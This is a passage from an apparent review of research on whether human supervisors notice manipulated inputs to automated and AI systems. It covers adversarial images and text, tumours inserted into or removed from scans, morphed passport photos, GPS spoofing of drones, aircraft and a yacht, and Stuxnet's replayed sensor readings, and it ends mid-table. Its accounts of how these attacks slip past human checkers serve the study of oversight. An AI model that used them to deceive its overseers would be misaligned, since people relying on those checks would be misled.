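People who see a picture correctly may still be able to work out what a machine has mistaken it for. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) recruited 1,800 people through Mechanical Turk. They told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers, with no time limit. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labeled as objects, such as a golden blob labeled a bagel. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time.

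In another experiment, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% matched the machine's choice more often than chance. Another group saw handwritten digits that a network had misread because of altered pixels. Asked to guess the network's answer with the true digit removed from the options, 89% beat chance. When the alteration was a small patch of noise in the corner of a photograph, 87% beat chance. Beating chance doesn't require much accuracy, however, especially with 48 options.

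Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed the conclusion. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and highly variable, and argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In five experiments of their own, they varied the images and answer options, and agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled for these features.

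The two sides are closer than this suggests. Zhou and Firestone themselves thought people were unlikely to name the machine's answer without some idea of the options. In a well-known example, faint noise added to a picture of a panda makes a network answer "gibbon", and they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it. People can sometimes decode a visible pattern when they have a short list of possible answers, but how well they seem to do depends heavily on which answers are listed.

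### Why these abilities differ

Suppose the thief in the drone example lays out a patterned tarpaulin that the software mistakes for a landing mark. An operator swayed by the pattern will also see a landing mark and let the drone land. An operator who can guess the machine's answer might work out the mistake after learning that the drone is landing in the wrong place. To detect the manipulation, an operator has to suspect that someone put the tarpaulin there to fool the software.

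Noticing a manipulation, resisting its influence and knowing its effect on a model are separate abilities. The noisy photographs in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment swayed people who could probably have seen that something was wrong if they had looked for longer. A student who notices a square on a picture of a stop sign can still read the sign, but may not know how the square affects a model. Being swayed is a weakness in a supervisor because it leads them to make the same mistake as the machine.

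Being able to guess the machine's answer mainly helps supervisors who already have a reason to investigate. Participants in Zhou and Firestone's experiments knew that the machine had given a surprising answer for every picture, whereas a supervisor has to find those pictures among ordinary ones. None of the forced-choice experiments let participants say that an image had been tampered with, so scores of 52% or 74% do not measure how often people detect tampering.

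### Altered sentences

Attackers usually manipulate text by replacing words with synonyms or other substitutes until the model changes its answer, while trying to keep the meaning the same. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used nine such attacks against models that classified reviews as positive or negative. The reviews were of films and services, and none was longer than 50 words.

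The researchers recruited 378 adults and told them that a program had replaced words in some texts. Each person first read five altered and five original reviews in random order, at their own pace, and never saw both versions of one review. They suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1, close to the result for images shown without a comparison image. The share of altered reviews they suspected ranged from 47% to 69% depending on the attack, and they suspected reviews more often when more words had been altered.

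Knowing that a text has been altered is easier than finding the alteration. People identified 45% of the replaced words in the altered reviews they suspected. With another set of reviews, the researchers told people how many words to look for, and people found 52%.

Readers relied heavily on whether the text made sense. They suspected 87% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated as unclear, and 26% of those they rated as very clear. People with professional-level English suspected 65% of altered reviews, compared with 55% to 57% among native speakers and people with limited English. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the professional group as more suspicious, so it may not have been better at telling altered reviews from unaltered ones.

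Some of the attacks also failed because they made the reviews' sentiment harder for readers to identify. Readers assigned the correct sentiment to 89% of the originals but only 72% of the altered reviews, and for two attacks the figure was 55%, little better than chance. If an edit makes people read a favourable review as unfavourable, a model that changes its answer hasn't made a mistake. A supervisor who agrees with the new answer may have missed the tampering, but hasn't missed a model error.

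Rewriting a whole statement may leave fewer traces than swapping words. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), researchers rewrote false personal accounts so that people or automated lie detectors would take them for true. Given a summary of the events, 244 people rated the rewritten accounts as realistic as the originals. This suggests that only some attacks produce awkward wording. The raters were not asked to look for rewriting, so the study does not show whether they would have spotted it.

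Some attackers want people to notice content that an automated filter misses. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) studies toxic messages hidden in unusual typography, which people can read but a language model fails to recognise. In one survey, participants saw two typographic versions of the same passage and chose the one that made the toxic content easier to recognise. A human moderator has a good chance of catching such a message if they see it as it appears on the screen, but may miss it if they see only the plain text that the filter receives.

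### How far these results apply to supervisors

Broad claims about whether people can see manipulations tend to mix different attacks and tasks. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) write in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that users are generally unable to detect adversarial images, but give no data. Liu and colleagues conclude that most attacks are not stealthy. The first claim fits the patches in *IAP*, and the second fits the squares in *Hide and Seek*. Both attacks use patches, and in both cases people could compare them with the original, so the disagreement comes mainly from differences between the attacks. For the colour filter, the comparison image accounts for most of the difference in results.

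Researchers who ask people to find tampering usually tell them it is present and often alter half or more of the items. If 1 image in 1,000 were altered and the students in *Hide and Seek* kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, about 1 alarm in 70 would be real when they saw the original alongside, 1 in 200 when they saw clean examples and 1 in 350 when they had nothing to compare. If 1 text in 1,000 were altered, about 1 alarm in 360 from Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers would be real. Hit and false-alarm rates could also change when people expect attacks to be rare.

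*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* includes a check that other studies could copy. The researchers worried that a warning about harmful language might lead people to see harm, so they ran two more surveys with the same warning and question but only harmless text. A session with only harmless text is also closer to a supervisor's ordinary shift.

Participants also had little else to do. Dyrmishi and colleagues came closest to giving people a second task by asking readers to judge each review's sentiment, grammar and clarity as well. But readers worked at their own pace, and questions about grammar and clarity direct attention to the places where a word swap is noticeable. An operator watching a map, a battery reading and a video feed gets no such prompt. Most participants were students or online recruits, who may lack the knowledge that professionals such as radiologists have of how their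 images normally look.

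## Reader studies: radiologists and document examiners shown altered images

If expertise helps people detect manipulated inputs, it should help radiologists and passport officers. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which professionals judge images that the researchers know to be altered or unaltered.

Only some of these studies concern attacks on a decision system. Two teams altered real scans and confirmed that the changes misled a diagnostic AI. Others showed radiologists computer-generated images but did not test them on a diagnostic AI. Still others used blended passport photographs, which can deceive both a face recognition system and the officer supervising it.

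### Adding and removing tumours

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a model to distinguish mammograms (breast X-rays) of women with and without cancer. They also trained two image generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and one to remove it from those showing cancer. When they altered 363 test images that the model had classified correctly, it gave the wrong diagnosis for 251 of them (69.1%). It was wrong on 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

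Unlike these alterations, the faint noise used in many laboratory experiments leaves the visible tissue unchanged, so Zhou and colleagues expect that a radiologist could easily see that the AI's answer didn't match the picture. They did not test this, but *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) provides some indirect support. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring mammograms to remove fine detail made neural networks less accurate but had no effect on ten radiologists. An attacker who changed only such detail might therefore mislead the network without changing the radiologist's diagnosis.

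Adding a tumour to an image or removing one takes away the protection of a radiologist's check. The model's answer fits the false evidence, as in the illusory attacks on AI agents, so a radiologist who checks the answer against the image will probably agree with it.

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested radiologists on this kind of attack using CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. The software cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, fills the gap with generated cancerous or healthy tissue, and adds noise to hide the blur this leaves. The process is automatic, so malware could run it inside a hospital. The researchers also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital network without the staff's knowledge.

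Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. On the unaltered scans, they found cancer in 29 of the 30 readings where it was present and never reported it where it was absent. But they diagnosed cancer in 99% of cases where a tumour had been inserted into the scan, and declared the patient healthy in 94% of cases where one had been removed, although the paper's table of individual results implies 90% for removals. The attack also misled an AI model that had won a million-dollar competition in lung cancer diagnosis.

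The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. When Mirsky and colleagues asked about the scans afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything abnormal, some noise where a tumour had been removed. The researchers suggest that the radiologists, who were looking for tumours rather than signs of editing, experienced inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task miss something obvious.

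### What a warning changes

Mirsky and colleagues then told the same radiologists about the attack and asked them to identify real, fake and removed tumours in 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with inserted tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. The paper also gives 70% and 90% for this trial, apparently because those averages include the AI model, which the attack misled every time.

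The warning clearly helped radiologists with inserted tumours, but for removals the change was about one reading out of 15, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a radiologist can examine a suspicious tumour closely, whereas a removal leaves nothing to draw attention to the spot. The radiologists did no better than guessing on removals: they correctly identified 2 of 30 and reported removals at 5 of 23 places where nothing had been removed.

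The quality of the forgery also affected detection. In a separate test, one of the radiologists looked at ten genuine cancer scans and ten scans with crudely pasted tumours, which cut across airways and had the wrong texture. The radiologist caught all ten forgeries but also called three of the genuine scans fake. Reviewing the 20 scans took about two hours.

Zhou and colleagues first asked five specialists in breast imaging to label 436 mammograms as real, not real or unsure, without asking for a diagnosis. Half the images were altered, though the readers did not know this. The readers then studied 100 examples, each showing a genuine mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them, before judging 440 new images.

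| Years of experience | Altered images identified | Genuine images identified | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 94% | 61% | 58% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| 12 | 35% | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 61% | 53% | 46% |

UPMC (2021), the hospital system where several of the researchers worked, reported in a press release that the radiologists were 29% to 71% accurate in judging whether images were authentic. Those figures are the hit rates, meaning the share of altered images they caught. Their overall accuracy before training was 53% to 82%. The radiologist with 14 years of experience had the lowest hit rate but was better at telling altered images from genuine ones (*d′* of about 1.0) than the one with 13 years (*d′* of 0.4), who caught far more altered images but also rejected about a third of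 the genuine ones.

Only one of the five readers became more accurate overall after the training, though Zhou and colleagues considered it promising for experienced readers. The radiologist with 13 years of experience went from catching 51% of altered images to 65%, but also went from rejecting 35% of genuine images to 51%. This reader had become more suspicious of all images, not better at telling altered ones from genuine ones. After the training, the least experienced reader flagged genuine images more often than altered ones.

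Asking radiologists to look for fakes can cause false alarms even when every image is genuine. Before the main test, the radiologists judged 100 genuine mammograms without knowing whether any were fake, and three of the five recognised no more than 60% of them as genuine. One of those three recognised 60% of genuine images in this session but 94% in the next, when half the images were altered. Zhou and colleagues think seeing fakes helped readers to recognise real images. A radiologist who gets a warning at a hospital with no recent attacks would have no fakes to learn from. The researchers had also shrunk the mammograms, which may have made genuine ones look odd, although the readers had first seen 100 examples at that size.

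### Entirely synthetic images

*The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, also compared readers before and after a warning. It asked 17 radiologists to diagnose 154 X-rays and rate their quality. ChatGPT had generated half of the images. Without being told, seven of the radiologists (41%) said that the set contained AI-generated images.

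The 41% refers to seven of the 17 radiologists, and is not a detection rate for images. A radiologist who recognised a single fake could count as having noticed, while the other ten looked at 77 fakes without identifying any as AI-generated. According to the publisher's press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the researchers had asked whether they noticed anything unusual, which is more prompting than radiologists get at work. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be between 18% and 67%.

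After learning that some images were synthetic, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the images as real or fake, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Their average accuracy was 70% on a second set, in which the fakes came from RoentGen, a program built to generate chest X-rays. In the journal abstract, 62% to 78% is the margin of uncertainty around that average, though RSNA presents it as the range of scores.

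The 41% and the 75% measure different things, so comparing them does not show how much the warning helped. Accuracy alone also does not show how often radiologists called genuine X-rays fake. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays went undetected. If that refers to the ChatGPT set, the warned radiologists must have called about 30% of its genuine X-rays fake, and their *d′* was about 1.4.

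In a larger study with similar results, Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh showed 182 radiologists 20 synthetic images and 10 real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. The radiologists correctly identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, a *d′* of about 1.6. They did better on X-rays and ultrasound than on CT and MRI scans, but the differences may be due to chance because there were so few images of each type.

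*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes but wrongly flagged just 7.6% of the real X-rays. Their *d′* was about 1.3, close to the figure for the ChatGPT images, so much of the drop in the hit rate reflects reluctance to call an image fake. The readers did not know that 80% of the images were synthetic.

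The radiologists caught 56.1% of the images that a model generated from a written description alone, but 34.0% of those it made by adding a disease to a healthy person's X-ray. The second method is much closer to tampering with a patient's scan, because most of the anatomy and texture comes from a real image.

Radiologists spotted many of the edited X-rays they had missed when they saw them beside real ones. Wang and colleagues paired each missed image with a real X-ray of the same disease and asked the radiologist who had missed it which was fake. The radiologists chose correctly 79% of the time for one model and 84% for the other, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

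Hospitals rarely have such pairs, but they often have a patient's earlier scans and notes. Zhou and colleagues point out that these records could reveal that a patient's image had been replaced with an entirely different one. The records would be less useful for detecting an inserted tumour, because a real tumour could also have appeared since the earlier scans.

### Blended passport photographs

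A face morph is a digital blend of two people's photographs that looks enough like both to pass for either. Someone with no criminal record can apply for a passport using the blend, then give the passport to a wanted accomplice. Watermarks and special inks don't prevent this, because the passport is genuine. Many airports check passports with automated gates. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that human operators supervise these gates and can override them.

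*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested how well professionals from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport caseworkers and face examiners, could detect morphed face photographs. In one test, 410 of them judged single photographs, which may be all that an official handling an application has. In the other, 469 judged a photograph beside a trusted image taken at an automated border gate, much as a border official can compare a photograph with the traveller. The researchers had carefully retouched the morphs to remove traces of blending. The professionals missed a sizable number of morphs and were, on the whole, less accurate than four automated detectors.

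Godage and colleagues also review a 2020 study by Makrushin and colleagues, which suggests that seeing the traveller helps a lot. People detected about 65% of morphs from a photograph alone, and the reported rate was about 94% when they could compare the photograph with a short video of the traveller. Skilled and unskilled observers differed by less than three percentage points in each test. However, the video test also included ordinary matches and impostors, so the higher figure may partly reflect success at plain face matching.

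The traveller's face gives a supervisor something independent to check the photo against, but it is less useful than an unaltered original would be, because the attacker has designed the morph to resemble the traveller. *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) tested this comparison with live faces. Students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, held up a passport-sized picture and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" People said yes to 83% of genuine photographs, 16% of photographs of someone else and 49% of morphs.

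The students then asked whether there was any reason not to accept the picture as identification. Of the 470 people who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like digital manipulation. After reading a sheet of tips on spotting morphs, people correctly identified 64% of the morphs, but they also called 36% of the genuine photographs of the person in front of them morphs. Their average sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.73. In another experiment, people who judged single photographs on a screen scored 0.22 without tips and 0.38 with them. Seeing the live face may explain part of the higher score on campus, but people there could also keep the tips in hand while they looked.

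Passport officers might not have done better than these students and staff. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested Australian officers on comparing photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else, and they were no more accurate than students. The photographs were unaltered, so these were errors in ordinary face matching. Kramer and colleagues cite an earlier study of morphs in which border guards did no better than university students and employees.

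One apparent exception comes from an error by Godage and colleagues, who report that experts in Kramer's experiments detected morphs with 56% accuracy and non-experts with 52%. Those experiments included no experts. The 56% figure is for a control group, and the 52% figure is for a group that had received training.

### Which kinds of experience help

Years of experience were not linked to accuracy in the Mount Sinai and Edinburgh studies, or in White and colleagues' study of passport officers. The medical studies mostly compared specialists with one another, so they do not show whether radiologists detect fakes better than untrained people.

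Being familiar with a particular kind of image seems to help a little. In the Mount Sinai study, where many of the fakes showed unnaturally smooth bones, radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did better than the other radiologists. In the Edinburgh study, radiologists whose specialism matched the image were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the others.

Familiarity with the manipulation itself may matter more. In a 2021 study that Godage and colleagues review, 14 people with extensive experience of morphs detected them with 97% accuracy, compared with 79% for 42 inexperienced people. Since 75 of the 90 images were morphs, answering "morph" every time would have scored at least 83%, which is better than the inexperienced group did. The experienced group's score suggests real skill, at least with the kinds of morph in that study.

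Skill at spotting crude face morphs, which blend photos of two people, may not carry over to better ones. In an earlier experiment, tips raised sensitivity (*d′*) from between 0.6 and 1.0 to between 2.3 and 2.7, but those morphs had visible flaws, such as the ghostly outline of a second head of hair, and the tips told people to look for them. When Kramer and colleagues repeated the experiment with retouched morphs, new tips did not improve detection. People who then practised on 20 pairs of faces, with feedback after each, picked out the morph 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and did not improve with practice.

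*Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* reports that clinicians recognised nearly all the images from an older kind of generator as AI-generated, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from a newer kind for real or adjusted photographs. Experience made little difference.

Individuals differ far more than these group averages suggest. Some of the passport officers White and colleagues tested were very accurate, even though the average was poor. An employer could therefore gain more by testing staff and giving this work to those who do well than by relying on seniority.

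Seniority might still help when readers can compare images. In the side-by-side test by Wang and colleagues, the two radiologists with 20 and 16 years of experience identified 91% to 98% of the fakes they had previously missed, while the two with 13 and 4 years identified 61% to 79%. There were only four readers, so the difference could reflect individual talent.

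## Simulator studies and incidents: operators and pilots given false signals

The radiologists and passport officers in the reader studies only had to judge images. People who operate drones, aircraft, ships and industrial plants have other work to do during an attack. Simulator studies and real incidents therefore come closest to ordinary supervision, although they provide less quantitative data.

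Most of the machines in these cases are conventional automation, such as autopilots that follow fixed rules and satellite receivers that only do arithmetic. But the supervisor is in much the same position as with AI. False input produces a false display, and the machine responds correctly to that input, so its behaviour matches the display. A drone steered by a neural network would look just as normal to its operator.

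People can learn exactly what an autopilot does, so an unexplained turn points to bad input, whereas the operator of an AI system may attribute the same turn to one of the AI's odd mistakes. These cases are also a poor guide to adversarial policies, because the attackers falsified information about the world rather than exploiting a learned blind spot.

Most of the cases involve GPS spoofing, in which a transmitter overpowers the satellites' weak signals with fake ones. A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from at least four satellites, and the civilian signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and unencrypted. Most devices "blindly" trust what they receive, according to Clausnitzer (2024) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Attackers often start by jamming the real signals with noise, so that the receiver loses them and finds only the fake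 ones when it searches again. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and regulators, says an aircraft's built-in check doesn't help. The check looks for one faulty satellite among many good ones, but when all the signals are fake, they agree with each other.

### Checking a drone's camera against the map

Researchers at Duke University had 36 people aged 19 to 34 operate a fleet of simulated drones. The drones flew themselves to a series of targets, where the operator counted road intersections in the camera image. The operator also had to steer the drones around hazard areas that appeared and vanished at random. Occasionally, a simulated attacker spoofed a drone's GPS, and the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course while the map showed the false position. The camera provided an independent check because it showed what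 was really below the drone.

A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds after each attack began. Each participant received 15 warnings, seven of which were false. After a warning, the operator compared the camera picture with the map and decided whether to take over the drone and send it home.

Operators identified 78% of the real attacks and wrongly judged the drone hacked after 16% of the false warnings. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was therefore about 1.8, slightly higher than radiologists achieved with synthetic X-rays, even though the operators had no special training in detecting spoofing and were managing up to six drones. Twelve of the 36 operators still lost at least one drone through a wrong judgement.

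These rates measure how well people check a warning. The researchers deliberately did not test whether people notice an attack without one. When an operator says the drone is hacked, the odds of a real attack rise about fivefold. With half the warnings genuine, about 85% of those verdicts were right. If only 1 warning in 20 were genuine, about 20% would be right.

Each participant did two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. The extra drones had no significant effect on how well people judged warnings or counted intersections, but people flew worse, and hazard areas did about three times as much damage to the drones. Detection may have held steady because the warnings meant that nobody had to remember to look for attacks.

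People who spent longer checking for spoofing were about as accurate as everyone else at the main task, counting intersections. However, every session included warnings, so we can't tell from this experiment how well people would have counted without them. People who spent longer counting judged slightly fewer warnings correctly.

Slow checks were wrong more often than quick ones. The Duke researchers took this as a sign that early decisions are better, but difficult cases probably both take longer and lead to more errors, in which case hurrying would not help.

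In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, participants made 641 comparisons between camera and map, which Elfar, Zhu and colleagues sorted by what the operator had looked at.

| Feature compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as an unusual building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Roads look like the best guide, but the differences are small enough to be chance. People also chose what to compare, and they may have used roads mainly where the roads were distinctive. A later paper, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), identified two main strategies and found no significant difference in how often they led to the right answer.

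The attacks in the experiment were abrupt. Elfar and colleagues also considered an attacker who adds a small error at each step, so that the drone's automatic checks never find a large discrepancy. Early in such an attack, the camera shows almost the same ground as the map, so an operator who checks then will probably see nothing wrong.

They responded by planning routes that make the operator's checks more reliable. They showed people 100 pairs of places and asked how similar each pair looked, then trained a model to predict from roads, terrain and landmarks whether an operator would judge a given pair correctly. Planning software uses those predictions to send the drone over places that are hard to confuse and to tell the operator when to check, while limiting the number of checks. The software doesn't know what the attacker has done, so it plans for every deviation the attacker could have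 introduced since the last successful check. An operator following this plan relies less on luck than one who checks at random, but the plan depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which came from unhurried judgements of similarity.

### Student pilots in a flight simulator

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* tested whether pilots would notice false GPS signals without being prompted. Thirty student pilots flew three short trips in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. No alarm sounded, and the pilots had no air traffic controller to ask.

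On the first trip, false course and distance readings led the pilot towards the wrong airport. On the second, during an approach to Tampa in poor weather, the readings pointed towards the wrong one of two parallel runways while the display showed too high a speed. On the third, the displayed airspeed fell to zero just after take-off.

Pilots could have found the error on each trip. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so on the first trip a pilot who compared the map with the main flight display would have seen the aircraft leaving its route. On the other two trips, the engine readings didn't fit the displayed speed, and on the approach a separate airspeed instrument also showed a different speed.

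Pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond to the anomaly. A Cessna flying at 110 knots covers about 2.6 kilometres in that time. Beginners averaged 52 seconds and the most experienced group 42 seconds.

All the pilots apparently assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Many then looked for evidence that fitted their first idea, regardless of how experienced they were. Some started the wrong emergency procedure, for example because they believed the airspeed indicator had failed, and ignored accurate instruments. The study has a separate category for dangerous outcomes, such as a very low approach or a steep dive to regain speed that the aircraft had never lost. More experienced pilots had fewer bad outcomes and were more likely to use the radio when unsure. The study doesn't report how many pilots overcame each attack.

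The pilots' first guess was more reasonable than it appears in the study. In a real Cessna 172, the airspeed reading comes from air-pressure sensors, which GPS spoofing does not affect. A pilot who sees airspeed fall to zero while the engine runs normally should suspect a blocked sensor or a broken instrument. The third trip, and part of the second, therefore tested how pilots handle a false instrument reading more than whether they can recognise GPS spoofing.

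Pilots spent about 71% of the observed time looking at the main flight display and related navigation figures, which left little for the map and the independent instruments. Those who looked at them more tended to respond later, though the link was weak. An observer timed the pilots' gaze with a stopwatch, and one person judged which pilots showed signs of bias, so these findings are rougher than the response times.

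### The yacht that followed a straight line

In June 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht they had been invited aboard, about 30 miles off the coast of Italy. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe how they made the attack look like an ocean current.

Wind and currents constantly push a ship sideways, and the crew steers against them to stay on the planned line. The team's transmitter first sent signals that matched the yacht's true position, then gradually took over and indicated a sideways drift of half a metre per second. The captain corrected for a nonexistent current, and each correction brought the dot on the chart back to the line while moving the yacht away from it.

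At about 15 knots, a drift of that size means steering roughly 4 degrees off the true course, which puts a ship 200 metres off course in just under seven minutes. Beyond 200 metres, the team raised the false drift to 2 metres per second, which meant steering about 15 degrees off. At 700 metres, they stopped the drift and left the yacht on a parallel track.

The navigation equipment raised no alarm. According to the Cockrell School of Engineering, where the team worked, Humphreys said that everyone could feel the ship turn while the chart showed a straight line. The turn would not have worried the crew, who had just ordered a course correction. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* adds that the captain and crew knew about the test beforehand but could not detect the changes, because they were too subtle and the yacht was out of sight of land. This was a single trial, and the crew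 were helping to stage a demonstration rather than trying to catch an attacker.

Bhatti and Humphreys built a detector that predicts a ship's position from its compass heading and its speed through the water, then compares the prediction with GPS. Its threshold has to allow for currents and wind, so an attack that stays within that allowance can go undetected. When they ran the recorded voyage through the detector afterwards, it also missed the slower first stage of the attack. In four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the periodic checks, it caught the faster second stage before the ship was 700 metres off course.

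In their model of worst-case attacks, an attacker who wants to push the ship 400 metres off course will usually succeed before the detector raises an alarm, but one who needs to push it 7 kilometres almost never will. A detector like this could therefore protect a ship crossing open water but fail to protect it in a narrow harbour approach.

The crew can also check by comparing the coastlines and buoys on radar with the chart. Bhatti and Humphreys expected this comparison, used properly, to improve security considerably. But even without an attack, the radar picture often lines up poorly with the chart because of tides, coarse charts and measurement errors. After such false alarms, many crews don't make the comparison or would not trust it, which helps an attacker.

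### Recorded readings at Natanz

The yacht's crew could at least feel the ship turn, but the operators of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz relied on a control room display. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, falsified the data sent to that display.

The plant used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. An early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that protected them and closed valves to raise the pressure inside. Ralph Langner, a control-systems engineer who analysed the code, found that it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack. The control room display and the automatic alarms both received the recording, so neither indicated a problem.

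A replay takes less work than the illusory attacks that Franzmeyer and colleagues designed, because the attacker doesn't need to simulate how the plant works. It is also easier to detect in principle. Real sensor readings contain random noise and almost never repeat exactly, and a recording doesn't respond when the operator changes something. Engineers can test for a replay by adding small random variations to the commands and checking that the readings follow. An operator who only watches the numbers has no reason to notice either flaw, because a well-run plant also produces steady readings.

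A later version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed, which Langner thought experienced staff might have heard without ear protection. Staff could also see that machines were breaking, but centrifuges of that design often broke anyway. A Belarusian antivirus company, rather than anyone at the plant, found the worm while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting, a fault unrelated to the centrifuges.

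### Aircraft and ships in service

Spoofing became a routine problem for airlines in 2023. Military units near conflict zones send false signals to confuse drones and missiles, and passing aircraft receive them too. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone targeting a civilian aircraft, and CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide for air traffic services, likewise describes civil operators as affected but not directly targeted. Most of the spoofing that airline crews have faced was therefore not designed to deceive them.

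OPSGROUP estimates that spoofed flights rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to about 1,500 a day by August. Many false signals place every aircraft in the area at one spot, such as Beirut airport. NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, reports jumps in GPS position of 50 to several hundred miles. The aircraft's clock may change, the displayed wind may stop making sense, or the terrain warning system may sound a "Pull up!" alert at cruising altitude. In a guide covered by AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* (2026), the FAA also advises pilots to look for time shifts, disagreements about position and oddities on the moving map.

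These are strong clues, but OPSGROUP reported in 2024 that no cockpit alert is specific to spoofing. A safety bulletin from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, still said in July 2026 that no specific crew alert showed whether interference was jamming or spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming quickly because systems lose their signal, but during spoofing the signal is still there, and crews have to work out from secondary failures that it is false.

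Some crews don't realise in time that a signal is false. Controllers regularly saw aircraft leaving Larnaca, Tel Aviv and Beirut fly the wrong departure route, sometimes towards restricted areas, and OPSGROUP reports that crews were often unaware of the error until controllers told them. In September 2023, a false signal nearly sent a private jet into Iran without clearance, according to The Wall Street Journal (2024). Several other crews reported almost landing on the wrong parallel runway after a small shift in the map, a situation similar to the one the student pilots faced at Tampa.

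Nobody knows how often crews notice spoofing without help. One air traffic control centre recorded 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing in seven months of 2024, and classed 595 of them as spoofing. In 382 of the 2,021 cases, the aircraft could no longer navigate by itself and needed a controller to steer it by radar. That figure shows how many crews depended on an independent channel after the interference began, but not who noticed first. Reports also leave out attacks that nobody recognised, and some crews told OPSGROUP they had stopped reporting spoofing because it had become so common.

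About three-quarters of the almost 2,000 people who answered OPSGROUP's survey said they had experienced spoofing. The survey can't be used to estimate how often people recognise spoofing, because they could not report attacks they had not recognised, and those who had recognised one were probably more likely to respond.

Unlike most supervisors, airline crews can know where attacks are likely. OPSGROUP considers a current map of spoofing areas the best tactical protection available. A crew can prepare about 45 minutes before entering a marked area, remove GPS from the navigation computer's inputs, and treat the first odd reading as a probable attack. Signal detection theory supports this, since a higher base rate of attacks justifies a lower threshold for suspecting one. Interference is no longer rare even across aviation as a whole. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio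 Frequency Interference* (2026), a risk assessment by the airlines' trade association, gives a provisional figure of 57 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, twice the 2021 rate. That figure covers lost signals, which crews notice far more easily than false positions.

The map does not help crews with false alarms from the aircraft itself. False terrain warnings are now so frequent that crews distrust them and react late. OPSGROUP's greatest safety concern was that the terrain warning system does not work properly after spoofing, even once the real GPS signal returns. The group also warned that crews might take genuine alerts less seriously. An attacker could therefore unintentionally cause a supervisor to miss an ordinary danger.

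Recognising the end of an attack is also difficult, because a receiver can keep false satellite data after the aircraft has left the area and may give normal-looking readings until it fails again. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces an FAA definition that also notes that the effects may be delayed and may continue after the spoofing stops.

The best-known case involving ships is similarly crude. In June 2017, the master of a ship in the Black Sea found that GPS placed the vessel at Gelendzhik airport in Russia, and other ships nearby had the same problem. An error like that is obvious to a master who can see that the ship is surrounded by water. There is no official count of how often ships' crews recognise subtler attacks.

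### Sudden jumps, slow drift and what gave them away

The size and speed of the change go a long way towards explaining who noticed.

| Case | What the attacker falsified | What happened |
|---|---|---|
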